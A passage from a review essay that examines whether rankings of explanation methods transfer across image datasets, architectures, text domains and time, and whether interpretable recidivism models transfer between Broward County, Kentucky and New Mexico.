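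So changing the architecture alone can reorder the methods. But this experiment measures localisation, and a faithful explanation may well highlight areas outside the bounding box if the network relies on the background. Nishankar and colleagues also tried two faithfulness measures. One found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57), and the other distinguished them only weakly.

### Meta-Rank

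Meta-Rank, a benchmark from *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024), separates the two influences better. It covers eight attribution methods, six architectures and four datasets: ImageNet, Places-365, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (satellite images). It also uses two removal orders, starting with either the most or the least important pixels. Duan and colleagues ran 26 of the 48 possible combinations of architecture, dataset and removal order. For three architectures and three datasets they ran every combination, so within that subset they could change one factor at a time.

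Two rankings count as strongly correlated here if their Spearman's rank correlation exceeds 0.8. Only 5 of 18 comparisons met that standard when just the dataset changed. On VGG-19, for example, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) is among the best methods for ImageNet and the third worst for Food-101. When just the architecture changed, 2 of 18 comparisons met the standard. Rankings from the two removal orders were never strongly correlated for the same dataset and network.

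Even a strong correlation leaves room for a different winner. With eight methods, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / 504

If the top method falls to fourth place and the three that overtake it each move up one, the squared rank changes sum to 9 + 3 = 12 and the correlation is 0.86. If it falls to sixth place, the correlation is still 0.64, which Duan and colleagues would call moderate.

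The rankings were much steadier within a single training run. Duan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the satellite images and compared the rankings after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. The rankings were almost the same from the 100th pass on, so a developer can probably keep using the same method while a model finishes training. But successive versions of one network share most of their weights, so this result doesn't show that a network retrained from scratch would give the same ranking.

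Duan and colleagues also tried a more careful removal test, which fills each gap with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels and was designed to make the two removal orders agree. Across four test cases that differed in dataset, network or removal order, no two rankings of the methods correlated strongly.

### From 26 rankings to one score

Meta-Rank combines the 26 rankings into a leaderboard. For each pair of methods, let P be the share of test cases in which A ranks above B. The scores should then satisfy

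score(A) − score(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If method A beats method B in three quarters of the cases, its score should be ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and eight scores usually can't match all 28 win rates exactly, so the fit is approximate. Input × gradient has the highest score at 2.32, followed by integrated gradients at 2.07 and DeepLIFT at 1.08. The plain gradient is near the middle at −0.05, and deconvolution, an early method related to guided backpropagation, is last at −3.97.

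The same formula converts the gaps back into win rates. The gap of 0.25 between the top two corresponds to a P of 56%, or about 15 of the 26 cases. The leader's gap over third-placed DeepLIFT corresponds to 78%, so someone who adopted the leader without further testing would do better with DeepLIFT in more than one case in five.

The score also doesn't show which datasets a method does badly on. A method that wins on all the satellite images and loses on all the photographs of food can get the same score as one whose wins are scattered, although the first is a safe choice for satellite images and a poor one for food. The leaderboard also favors methods that suit satellite images, because 10 of the 26 cases use them and only 4 use Places-365. Since only ranks count, a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

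### The same two networks on three datasets

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) gives more encouraging results. Kavak and Wachinger tested whether integrated gradients improves when an image-generating model supplies the path from the baseline to the picture, and concluded that it does not. They scored 15 methods on ImageNet, Oxford Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog) and Flowers-102. For all three datasets, they used the same image size and the same two architectures, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and PVT-v2 (a vision transformer).

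The table compares the rankings directly, using Spearman correlations computed from their scores. It covers the nine methods that run on both architectures, excluding the paper's own variants.

| What changes | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, with ResNet-50 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.45 to 0.82 |
| Dataset, with PVT-v2 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.63 to 0.93 |
| Architecture, on the same dataset | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.28 to 0.37 |

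The deletion ranking transfers well, especially on ResNet-50. The insertion ranking transfers less reliably between datasets and hardly at all between architectures. The two measures can rank the same method very differently. On ResNet-50, the absolute gradient, which ignores signs, is the worst of the nine methods at deletion on every dataset, but the best at insertion on Pets and Flowers and second best on ImageNet.

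These correlations are higher than one would expect from Meta-Rank. One likely reason is that Kavak and Wachinger fine-tuned the networks for Pets and Flowers from ImageNet weights, so the networks are closely related, somewhat like the successive versions of one network in Meta-Rank. The pictures are also alike, since most show a single animal, flower or object, whereas Meta-Rank includes aerial views of airports and forests. Neither paper tests whether these similarities account for the higher correlations.

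The method that Kavak and Wachinger recommend averages integrated gradients over 16 baselines of random noise. It has the best deletion score in all six combinations of dataset and architecture, though it needs 16 times as many gradient calculations as a single baseline. With ResNet-50, the absolute gradient has a better insertion score on both Pets and Flowers.

### Stability across datasets

Rankings of methods by stability look more consistent across datasets than rankings by faithfulness. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) compared four methods on four architectures and three datasets. They rotated each picture by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it. They kept only the cases in which the predicted class stayed the same, because an explanation ought to change when the prediction does. Their score,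 where 1 means no change, combines the visual similarity of the explanation maps before and after the alteration, the agreement in the order of their values and the overlap of their top 100 values.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

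The methods rank in the same order on all three datasets, and Grad-CAM is first for every architecture. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that stability depends mainly on the method. The average gap between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients is 0.21, while changing the architecture changes a method's score by at most 0.09.

I think this is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The networks were trained on ImageNet and not fine-tuned for the other datasets, so the study shows how the same networks behave on new pictures rather than how methods rank on networks trained for those pictures. On CIFAR-10, only 11.5% of the cases kept their predicted class and so counted towards the score. The published survival rates are also inconsistent. The highest rates listed for the five kinds of change average 41%, but the average for ImageNet is 63%.

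Part of Grad-CAM's lead also comes from how the score is computed. A faithful map should rotate with the picture, but the score compares the maps from before and after the rotation position by position. This penalizes a coarse blob less than a finely detailed map.

Nishankar and colleagues also measured stability under small changes to the input. On ResNet-50, they found the same order for these four methods. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer used in both studies, Grad-CAM came last of the four, with an instability score of 1.94. When they reran Grad-CAM on 100 images with different code, the score fell to 0.27, which would put it first. They attribute the difference to the software and to the layer from which Grad-CAM reads its activations. Two studies can therefore disagree about the same method on the same architecture because of an easily overlooked setting.

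### Satellite and medical images

Some results carry over between satellite image datasets. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compares methods on several of these datasets, and Grad-CAM is almost always the best at placing its scores on the labelled area. The best method for faithfulness depends on the measure. Occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time, leads on one, while Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT share the lead on another. On one further measure, the random baseline scores highest on every dataset, so that measure doesn't help in choosing a method.

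In medical imaging, the ranking of methods can depend on the details of the removal test, even on a single dataset. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a 2026 study of breast MRI scans, finds that the order of the methods changes with how the deleted parts of a scan are replaced. When a fixed grey value fills the deleted parts, the methods score about the same as random masking, probably because the altered scans are unlike those the network was trained on. Differences between the methods appear when the researchers instead stop the network from attending to the deleted parts.

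The network also affects results on chest X-rays. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* cites a study in which XRAI gave the most repeatable explanations on InceptionV3 but performed differently on DenseNet-121. Reproducibility between architectures was low throughout. The paper also cites a comparison in which all seven methods were significantly worse than radiologists at locating the abnormality.

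To create medical benchmarks with a known right answer, researchers sometimes insert an artificial lesion into a scan and check whether the explanation finds it. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that such lesions often stand out, so a method that highlights any striking area will score well. Gevaert and colleagues raise the same concern about impact coverage, because the patches that fool a network tend to have strong contrasts. A method that does well on such a test may still fail on scans where the signs of disease are faint.

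## Text classifiers: explaining predictions outside the training domain

Most of the image studies used a separate network for each dataset. Text classifiers are often applied to new data without retraining. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested whether explanations stay faithful in that situation.

### Six sets of reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, on each of six review datasets. The datasets form two groups of three. They explained each classifier's predictions on test reviews from its own dataset and from the other two in its group. This gives 18 pairs of training and test data, 12 of them out-of-domain.

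| Training data | Average length in words | Classes | F1 in-domain | F1 on the two other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 17 | 2 | 90.1 | 84.3, 87.9 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 241 | 2 | 91.1 | 85.8, 91.0 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 154 | 2 | 96.9 | 86.8, 88.6 |
| Amazon, digital music | 38 | 3 | 70.6 | 61.2, 64.6 |
| Amazon, pantry goods | 24 | 3 | 70.2 | 59.5, 64.5 |
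| Amazon, musical instruments | 66 | 3 | 71.5 | 61.3, 68.2 |

The F1 score here is an average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Between 87% and 94% of the Amazon reviews are positive. A classifier that always predicted "positive" would be right about nine times in ten, but its F1 would be just over 30.

Three of the five attribution methods also appear in the image studies: integrated gradients, input × gradient and DeepLIFT. The fourth is plain attention, which scores each word by its attention weight αᵢ. The fifth, scaled attention, multiplies that weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it, αᵢ × ∂ŷ/∂αᵢ, so a word with a large weight gets a low score if changing the weight would hardly affect the output. The comparison also includes a random baseline.

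### The two measures

Chrysostomou and Aletras use versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the removal tests from ERASER. Let p(ŷ | x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class ŷ on the full text x. R is the extract, meaning the words that the explanation ranks highest, x∖R is the text without them, and 0 is a blank text. Sufficiency is

Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R))

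NormSuff(R) = (Suff(R) − Suff(0)) / (1 − Suff(0))

and comprehensiveness is

Comp(R) = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖R))

NormComp(R) = Comp(R) / (1 − Suff(0))

Higher is better for both normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness. The denominator in each is the drop in probability when the whole text is removed. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a full review, 0.5 on a blank text, 0.8 on the extract alone and 0.7 on the review without the extract. Removing the whole text lowers the probability by 0.4. The extract alone recovers 0.3 of that, so normalised sufficiency is 0.75. Removing only the extract lowers the probability by 0.2, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.5. The published scores are averages over extracts of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text.

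The formulas are undefined if the model is as confident in its answer on a blank text as on the review, because the denominator is then zero. This could matter for the Amazon data, where a classifier may well label a blank text positive. Researchers still use both measures, for example on court documents in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

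### Why the scores rise out-of-domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, as predictions become less accurate. Instead, the scores often rose. Here is DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness for the classifier trained on Yelp:

| Test reviews | DeepLIFT | Random | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.24 |
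| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

DeepLIFT beats random word deletion by 0.04 on all three datasets. Its faithfulness score in the first column is over 40% higher on IMDB than on Yelp, but the random baseline rises by the same amount. Either the classifier's predictions on unfamiliar reviews shift more easily when words are deleted, or blanking the whole text changes them less, which shrinks the score's denominator. Random comprehensiveness is higher than in-domain for 10 of the 12 out-of-domain pairs.

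Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading and recommend comparing them with a random baseline. They don't settle whether to subtract the baseline or divide by it. Dividing would turn DeepLIFT's constant margin into a slight decline, as the last column shows.

For other pairs, even subtracting the random baseline turns an increase into a decrease. DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness for the IMDB classifier rises from 0.25 in-domain to 0.33 on SST, but its margin over random shrinks from 0.09 to 0.06. With the SST classifier, however, scaled attention's margin grows from 0.20 in-domain to 0.31 on IMDB. Across the 12 out-of-domain pairs, its margin is larger than in-domain in six, smaller in five and unchanged in one, so there is no general loss of faithfulness outside the training domain.

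The random baseline corrects for the lowest score one should expect, but the highest possible score also varies between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four yes/no features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, so both output 1 when all the features are present. Removing the features from largest weight to smallest lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the average is 0.90. Both orderings are perfect explanations, but the second scores higher because its model relies mostly on one feature. Dividing each score by the drop in output for a blank input doesn't remove the difference, because that drop is 1 for both models.

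Edin and colleagues therefore search for the best and worst removal orders for each text and rescale the score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score before rescaling was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. If the highest possible score differed that much between two of the test sets in the table above, a margin of 0.04 could be more than a fifth of the possible improvement over random on one and about a fifteenth on the other.

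They name the study by Chrysostomou and Aletras among those whose conclusions may need another look. Rankings of methods for a single model are more reliable, because rescaling changes them less than it changes rankings of models. On five datasets, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness rankings before and after rescaling was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods, but as low as 0.25 for models.

### Scaled attention comes first in every pairing

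Scaled attention has the highest average sufficiency and comprehensiveness in all 18 pairs of training and test data, often by a wide margin. For the SST classifier on IMDB reviews, scaled attention has a comprehensiveness of 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the runner-up. The lead is much smaller with the Yelp classifier, and it disappears for some extract lengths. When the extract is only 2% of an SST sentence, scaled attention has lower comprehensiveness than integrated gradients (0.09 against 0.12) and slightly lower sufficiency than random words.

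The rest of the ranking transfers poorly. DeepLIFT beats the random baseline on comprehensiveness in all nine pairs of film and restaurant reviews, but in only one of the nine Amazon pairs. The training data can change the ranking even when the test reviews stay the same. On reviews of musical instruments, plain attention is the second-best method for the classifier trained on reviews of pantry goods, with a comprehensiveness of 0.40. For the classifier trained on instrument reviews, it is the worst of the five methods, at 0.26, and no better than random.

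A developer with a BERT sentiment classifier therefore has good reason to try scaled attention first. But the result covers only one architecture and one task, and sentiment is an easy case for transfer because words such as "good" mean much the same in every kind of review. Architecture can matter a great deal. Edin and colleagues trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on film reviews. On longer Yelp reviews, their best attribution method had a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa.

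The method can also keep its lead across domains while its explanations change. In a short review that called some food delicious and well priced, scaled attention picked out "delicious" for the classifier trained on pantry goods and more general words of praise for the two classifiers trained on music products.

Chrysostomou and Aletras compared the top 10% of words that explanation methods chose for classifiers with different training data. On IMDB reviews, the words scaled attention chose for the classifiers trained on IMDB and Yelp overlapped by 21%, compared with 61% for integrated gradients and 10% for random choices. Integrated gradients' comprehensiveness on these reviews was only 0.08 above random for one classifier and 0.05 for the other, so its high overlap isn't evidence that it is more faithful. A faithful method should highlight different words if the classifiers rely on different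 words.

### Later texts and a different way of training

A classifier's data also change over time. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on older texts and explained its predictions on newer ones. They used eight attribution methods and six datasets, including news topics, fact-checks and reviews. They report each score as a ratio to a random baseline, so 1 means no better than random.

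On five of the datasets, scaled attention has the highest comprehensiveness in every period. For news topics, its ratio is 2.95 on texts from the training period and 3.08 on the latest texts. This extends the earlier result beyond sentiment.

The exception is a dataset of stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false. Scaled attention's ratio there is 2.85 for the training period, which ends in May 2019, but falls to 0.99 for the following year and is 1.06 for the next 14 months. Plain attention does slightly better on the later stories, at 1.12 and 1.18. The classifier's F1 barely changes across the three periods (71.1, 70.6 and 73.5), so anyone monitoring only F1 would miss the drop in scaled attention's ratio. Zhao and colleagues still describe scaled attention as the most robust method, which is fair as an average over the datasets but would mislead anyone who works with fact-checks.

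The way a model is trained can also change which method explains its predictions best. Li, He and colleagues (2023) developed a training method called REGEX in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* and tested it on the same review datasets. REGEX penalises the classifier if small changes to the input have a large effect on its output, and pushes the attention weights towards the scores from integrated gradients.

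DeepLIFT gains the most from this. For the Yelp classifier, its comprehensiveness rises to 0.63 on Yelp, 0.55 on SST and 0.70 on IMDB, while the random scores stay between 0.10 and 0.16. Its margin over random, previously 0.04 on each dataset, is now 0.53, 0.39 and 0.57. For the classifier trained and tested on pantry goods, DeepLIFT rises from below random to first, just ahead of scaled attention (0.52 against 0.50). Plain attention, which had ranked second there, falls to 0.14, about the same as random.

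These reversals occur with the same architecture and the same reviews, so a ranking from ordinary BERT classifiers may not hold for BERT classifiers trained differently. It is less clear whether REGEX makes explanations more faithful. Edin and colleagues also list this study among those that compare scores across models, and a classifier that had only learned to rely on fewer words would also score higher. Another small flaw is that Li and colleagues average over five extract lengths, but their baseline figures match those of Chrysostomou and Aletras, who used four. That difference is unlikely to account for gains this large.

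### Models that classify from an extract

A select-then-predict model avoids part of the problem by design. An extractor picks some words from the text, and a classifier makes its prediction from those words alone. The extract is faithful in the sense that the classifier can't have used anything outside it, but it doesn't explain why the extractor chose those words or how the classifier weighed them.

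Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such designs. FRESH uses an attribution method to rank words by their importance to an ordinary BERT classifier, keeps the top few, and trains a second BERT on these extracts. HardKuma trains the extractor and classifier together and uses an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The table gives F1 scores outside the training domain, with FRESH using scaled attention to rank the words.

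| Trained on, tested on | BERT, full text | FRESH | LSTM, full text | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, IMDB | 84.3 | 81.8 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| SST, Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| IMDB, SST | 85.8 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 73.6 |
| IMDB, Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 47.2 |
| Yelp, SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| Yelp, IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 73.3 |

On the Amazon reviews, FRESH scores 0.7 to 5.5 points below the full-text BERT, and HardKuma scores within 2 points of the full-text LSTM. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models are usable outside their training domain. They found no significant difference between HardKuma and the LSTM in 9 of the 12 out-of-domain pairs, and none between FRESH and BERT in 5 of the 12 when FRESH used scaled attention or DeepLIFT.

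The count of nine slightly overstates how well HardKuma does. From SST to IMDB, it scores 6 points lower than the LSTM, but its five training runs vary so much (a standard deviation of 15 points) that the test can't detect a difference of that size. From IMDB to Yelp, the two are comparable because both fail. Random guessing between two equally common classes would give an F1 of about 50. The models trained on Yelp show the clearest losses, of 8 to 28 points. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that HardKuma learns more domain-specific detail from Yelp because that training set is so large.

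FRESH's worst result, 59.3 from Yelp to SST, is not inevitable. With extracts from a REGEX-trained classifier, Li and colleagues raised it to 82.0.

The attribution method with the best removal scores often doesn't supply the best extracts for FRESH. From Yelp to SST, scaled attention has the best average removal scores of the five methods but gives FRESH its lowest F1. Only four of the 36 correlations that Chrysostomou and Aletras calculated between removal scores and FRESH's performance were significant. Zhao and colleagues found a similar conflict on the later fact-checks. FRESH with scaled attention reached F1 scores of 72.1 and 74.2, slightly better than BERT on the full text, even though scaled attention's extracts scored about as highly as random words on the removal test.

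Zhao and colleagues take such conflicts as a reason to distrust sufficiency. The conflicts may also arise because FRESH, like the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, trains a new classifier, which can learn to use words the original ignored.

### Explanations in sentences

Language models can also explain an answer in sentences. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested how well this ability carries over to 19 unfamiliar datasets. They fine-tuned two fairly small models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, to give an answer and an explanation together. They chose these models partly because the pretraining data are public, which let them check that the models had not already seen the test datasets.

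The training examples came from either e-SNLI, in which people explain whether one sentence follows from another, or e-FEVER, in which GPT-3 explains whether evidence supports a claim. The test datasets cover fact-checking, spotting false statements in machine-written summaries, and judging sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI. A separate model scored how acceptable each explanation was, from 0 to 100.

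| Model and training data | Sentence pairs | Fact-checking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all of e-SNLI | 44.4 | 28.9 | 19.6 |
| T5, all of e-FEVER | 18.5 | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| OLMo, small sample of e-SNLI | 38.6 | 26.2 | 17.9 |
| OLMo, small sample of e-FEVER | 36.6 | 27.6 | 22.1 |

T5 trained on e-FEVER is by far the worst of the four on sentence pairs but narrowly the best on summaries. The scoring model was trained on explanations of sentence pairs, which may favour that task, and its scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (0.48). But the human raters also rated the explanations for summaries lowest, perhaps because the source documents are so long.

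More training data did not always help. Human raters gave OLMo's explanations 0.64 out of 1 when the model was trained on a small, selected sample of e-SNLI, and 0.41 when it was trained on the full dataset. Yang and colleagues suspect that the longer training made the model lose some of what it had learned earlier.

All these ratings measure whether an explanation justifies the correct answer, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness. This is partly why researchers also study features and probes inside language models.

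Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, did measure faithfulness, but they were studying whether adding written explanations to the worked examples in a prompt helps language models answer correctly. They tested four models on six benchmarks, and the explanations often helped on the classification ones. Swapping in explanations from another dataset removed some of the benefit, so part of it came from the explanations' content.

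Dhaini and colleagues also tried choosing the examples whose explanations, written by the model itself, scored highest for faithfulness. Accuracy rose only slightly on average and fell for some combinations of task and model. Their two faithfulness measures often led to different choices of explanations.

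## Interpretable recidivism models in Florida and Kentucky

A model that people can read directly needs no separate explanation method, so it has no attributions that could become unfaithful on new data. But if a court uses such a model from another state, the reasons behind its predictions may not hold locally. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, tested this with records from Broward County, Florida, and from Kentucky. Rudin, a co-author, recommends readable models for high-stakes decisions.

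### Two sets of records

Wang and colleagues used 1,954 of the 11,757 pretrial defendants in ProPublica's Broward files. For these people they could also compute the Arnold Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published points table that many US courts use. The Kentucky data cover 250,778 people. In each place they predicted six types of new offence (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanor) within six months and within two years, which makes twelve prediction problems.

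In Kentucky, recidivism means a new charge that ends in conviction. In Broward, it means any new charge, because the researchers had no information on how later charges ended. The paper's summary gives only the Kentucky definition, which differs from the rearrest label in ProPublica's data. The inputs differ in the same way, since "prior arrests" means all arrests in Broward but only arrests that led to a conviction in Kentucky. These differences in definition probably explain part of the gap in two-year recidivism, which is 45.5% in Broward and 20.4% in Kentucky.

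### Readable models kept up in both places

Wang and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC for predicting any new offence within two years.

| Model | Kind | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with many features | Opaque | 0.670 | 0.745 |
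| Random forest | Opaque | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| XGBoost | Opaque | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Additive stumps | Readable | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| Decision tree | Readable | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| RiskSLIM | Readable | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| PSA | In use in courts | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | In use in courts | 0.631 | – |

The explainable boosting machine adds up a curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The additive stumps model adds up weights for thresholds such as "three or more prior arrests". RiskSLIM produces a short table of whole-number points. Wang and colleagues count logistic regression as opaque here because it may use dozens of features.

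The best interpretable model scored within 0.02 of the best opaque model on all six two-year prediction problems in both places. In Broward County, it scored slightly higher on three of them, though differences that small are well within random variation. In Kentucky, XGBoost always scored higher than the best interpretable model, by 0.007 to 0.009. The finding that interpretable models perform nearly as well as opaque ones therefore transferred, at least between these two places.

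The simplest models, points tables that a judge could add up by hand, scored about 0.05 below the best opaque model in both Broward and Kentucky. The interpretable models also ranked differently in the two places. The decision tree was the worst of the four on five of the six two-year problems in Broward, whereas RiskSLIM was the worst on all six in Kentucky.

### Training in one place and testing in the other

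For the transfer test, Wang and colleagues kept only the features that both datasets share. They trained each model in one place, tested it in the other, and compared it with a model trained and tested in the same place. These are again the results for any new offence within two years:

| Model | Broward, trained locally | Broward, trained in Kentucky | Kentucky, trained locally | Kentucky, trained in Broward |
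|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Additive stumps | 0.644 | 0.608 | 0.747 | 0.653 |
| Decision tree | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.626 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |

For all nine kinds of model tested, the imported model scored 0.03 to 0.06 below the local one in Broward and 0.05 to 0.12 below it in Kentucky. Whether a model was interpretable made little difference. In Kentucky, the gap was smallest for the explainable boosting machine and largest for the decision tree, both of which are interpretable.

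The larger losses in Kentucky are partly due to sample size. The Broward models were trained on data from about 1,560 people, compared with about 200,000 for the Kentucky models. The Broward results are better evidence that the places differ, because the Kentucky models usually performed worse there than the local models despite having over a hundred times as much training data.

The features must relate to the outcome differently in the two datasets, because the gap in reoffending rates can't explain the loss in AUC by itself. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that overestimates everyone's risk by the same factor keeps its AUC. But this test can't separate differences between Florida and Kentucky from the effect of counting charges in one and convictions in the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the counting rule may explain some of the discrepancy.

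A court that checked only the imported model's AUC could miss that a locally trained model performs better. The explainable boosting machine trained in Broward scored 0.663 there and 0.704 in Kentucky, so it would seem to have improved, but a model trained in Kentucky scored 0.750.

### The same formula with different reasons

RiskSLIM produced these two points tables for any new offence within two years. Each line is worth one point.

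| Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the current charge | Two or more prior arrests |
| Four or more prior misdemeanor charges | Three or more prior arrests |
| A charge within the last three years | Five or more prior arrests |

Both tables convert the total into a risk with the same formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − score))

Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 therefore mean risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. The two tables can rank the same two people in opposite orders. A 25-year-old man whose only previous arrest was last year gets two points from the Broward table, a risk of 50%, and none from the Kentucky table, a risk of 12%. A 45-year-old man with five felony convictions from separate arrests, all more than three years old, gets no points in Broward, a risk of 12%, and three in Kentucky, a risk of 73%.

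Both tables are faithful explanations because each one is the model. The Kentucky explanation is also stable. Wang and colleagues trained RiskSLIM five times on overlapping parts of the data, and for each two-year problem at least four of the five runs gave the same table. An explanation can therefore be faithful and stable under resampling but still be wrong about another state.

The clearest difference is in how reoffending varies with age. In Broward, the share of people who reoffend is highest between about 18 and 29 and then falls. In Kentucky, it peaks in the early to mid-thirties. A rule that adds a point for being 31 or under picks out the riskiest group in Broward, but in Kentucky it would give a point to people of 20 and none to people of 33, who are near the peak. All six two-year tables for Broward use current age or age at first charge. Wang and colleagues write that none of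 the Kentucky tables uses age, but their appendix shows two that do, for violent crime (27 or under) and for felonies (43 or under).

The age curves exaggerate the difference somewhat, because they don't hold criminal history constant, and people in their thirties have had more time to build up a record. In the additive stumps model for Kentucky, which does account for criminal history, being 20 or younger multiplies the odds of reoffending by only about 1.4 compared with being 48 or older, while having five or more prior arrests multiplies them by about 4. In the Broward points table, being 31 or under multiplies the odds by 2.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that age may be why the models don't transfer, but they did not repeat the transfer test without it.

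A court could repair part of an imported table with little work by keeping the points and re-estimating the risk for each total. If Broward and Kentucky differed only in how common reoffending is, two points on the Broward table would mean a risk of about 23% in Kentucky instead of 50%. Re-estimating would correct the average risk, but the 25-year-old would still rank above the 45-year-old.

### The case for training locally, and its costs

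Wang and colleagues conclude that each place should train its own model and update it periodically. The transfer test supports local training, with exceptions. Kentucky's points table predicted felonies within two years slightly better in Broward than Broward's own table did (0.614 against 0.603). That difference may be chance, but it shows that a small county might gain little from training its own model. They did not test periodic updating, and base that advice on other studies of how crime changes over time.

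They also argue that a state-level model improves on a national one such as the PSA, whose designers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions. In Kentucky, the explainable boosting machine clearly beats the PSA, by 0.04. But most of that gain seems to come from using a more complex model, because the PSA is a points table and Kentucky's own points table scores no better (0.708 against the PSA's 0.711). In Broward, the local points table beats the PSA by 0.02, about one standard deviation of the results.

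A table built in one place scores lower than the PSA when used in the other. Kentucky's table scores 0.568 in Broward, where the PSA scores 0.605, and Broward's table scores 0.649 in Kentucky, where the PSA scores 0.711. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the PSA has seven lines and these tables have three, but I think it suggests that a court without enough data of its own should prefer a tool built from many places to one built for a single other state.

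Small samples also make it hard to check a model for fairness. Wang and colleagues ran their fairness analysis only on the Kentucky data, because splitting the Broward data by race or sex and by outcome left groups too small to give reliable results. Even in Kentucky, the points table's AUC was 0.62 for people recorded as neither Black nor white, who make up 2.5% of the data, and about 0.71 for the other two groups.

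A local model also learns any bias in the local records. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that many crimes never reach police or court records, and that the share missing can vary with place, time and police resources. Suppose 40% of released defendants reoffend in each of two counties, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in one county and a quarter in the other. Local models would estimate the average risk at 20% and 10%, and each would look well calibrated against its own county's records. Kentucky's conviction label excludes charges that did not lead to conviction, but it still misses undetected crime, and convictions depend on local prosecutors and courts.

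The review treats outcomes that depend less on the police, such as failing to appear in court, as more reliable, but these have local problems too. Severson and Ferguson (2024), in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, found that the share of defendants in this New Mexico county who missed a hearing rose from 19.7% before the Covid-19 pandemic to 33.5% after it. They think the main cause was probably a 2022 court order that required extra hearings, which gave people more chances to miss one.

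### One points table within New Mexico

New Mexico allows a more direct test of whether one line of a points table means the same thing in different places, because 12 of the state's 13 judicial districts use the PSA. The PSA's scale for new criminal activity gives two of a possible 13 points to anyone aged 22 or younger, and the total converts to a score from 1 to 6. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined the PSA in two judicial districts outside Bernalillo County.

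| | Bernalillo County | First and Thirteenth Districts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 22,387 | 10,872 |
| AUC for new criminal activity | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| New criminal activity at score 1 | about 8% | 8% |
| New criminal activity at score 6 | about 30% | 40% |
| Age at current arrest | No significant correlation | Most important factor |

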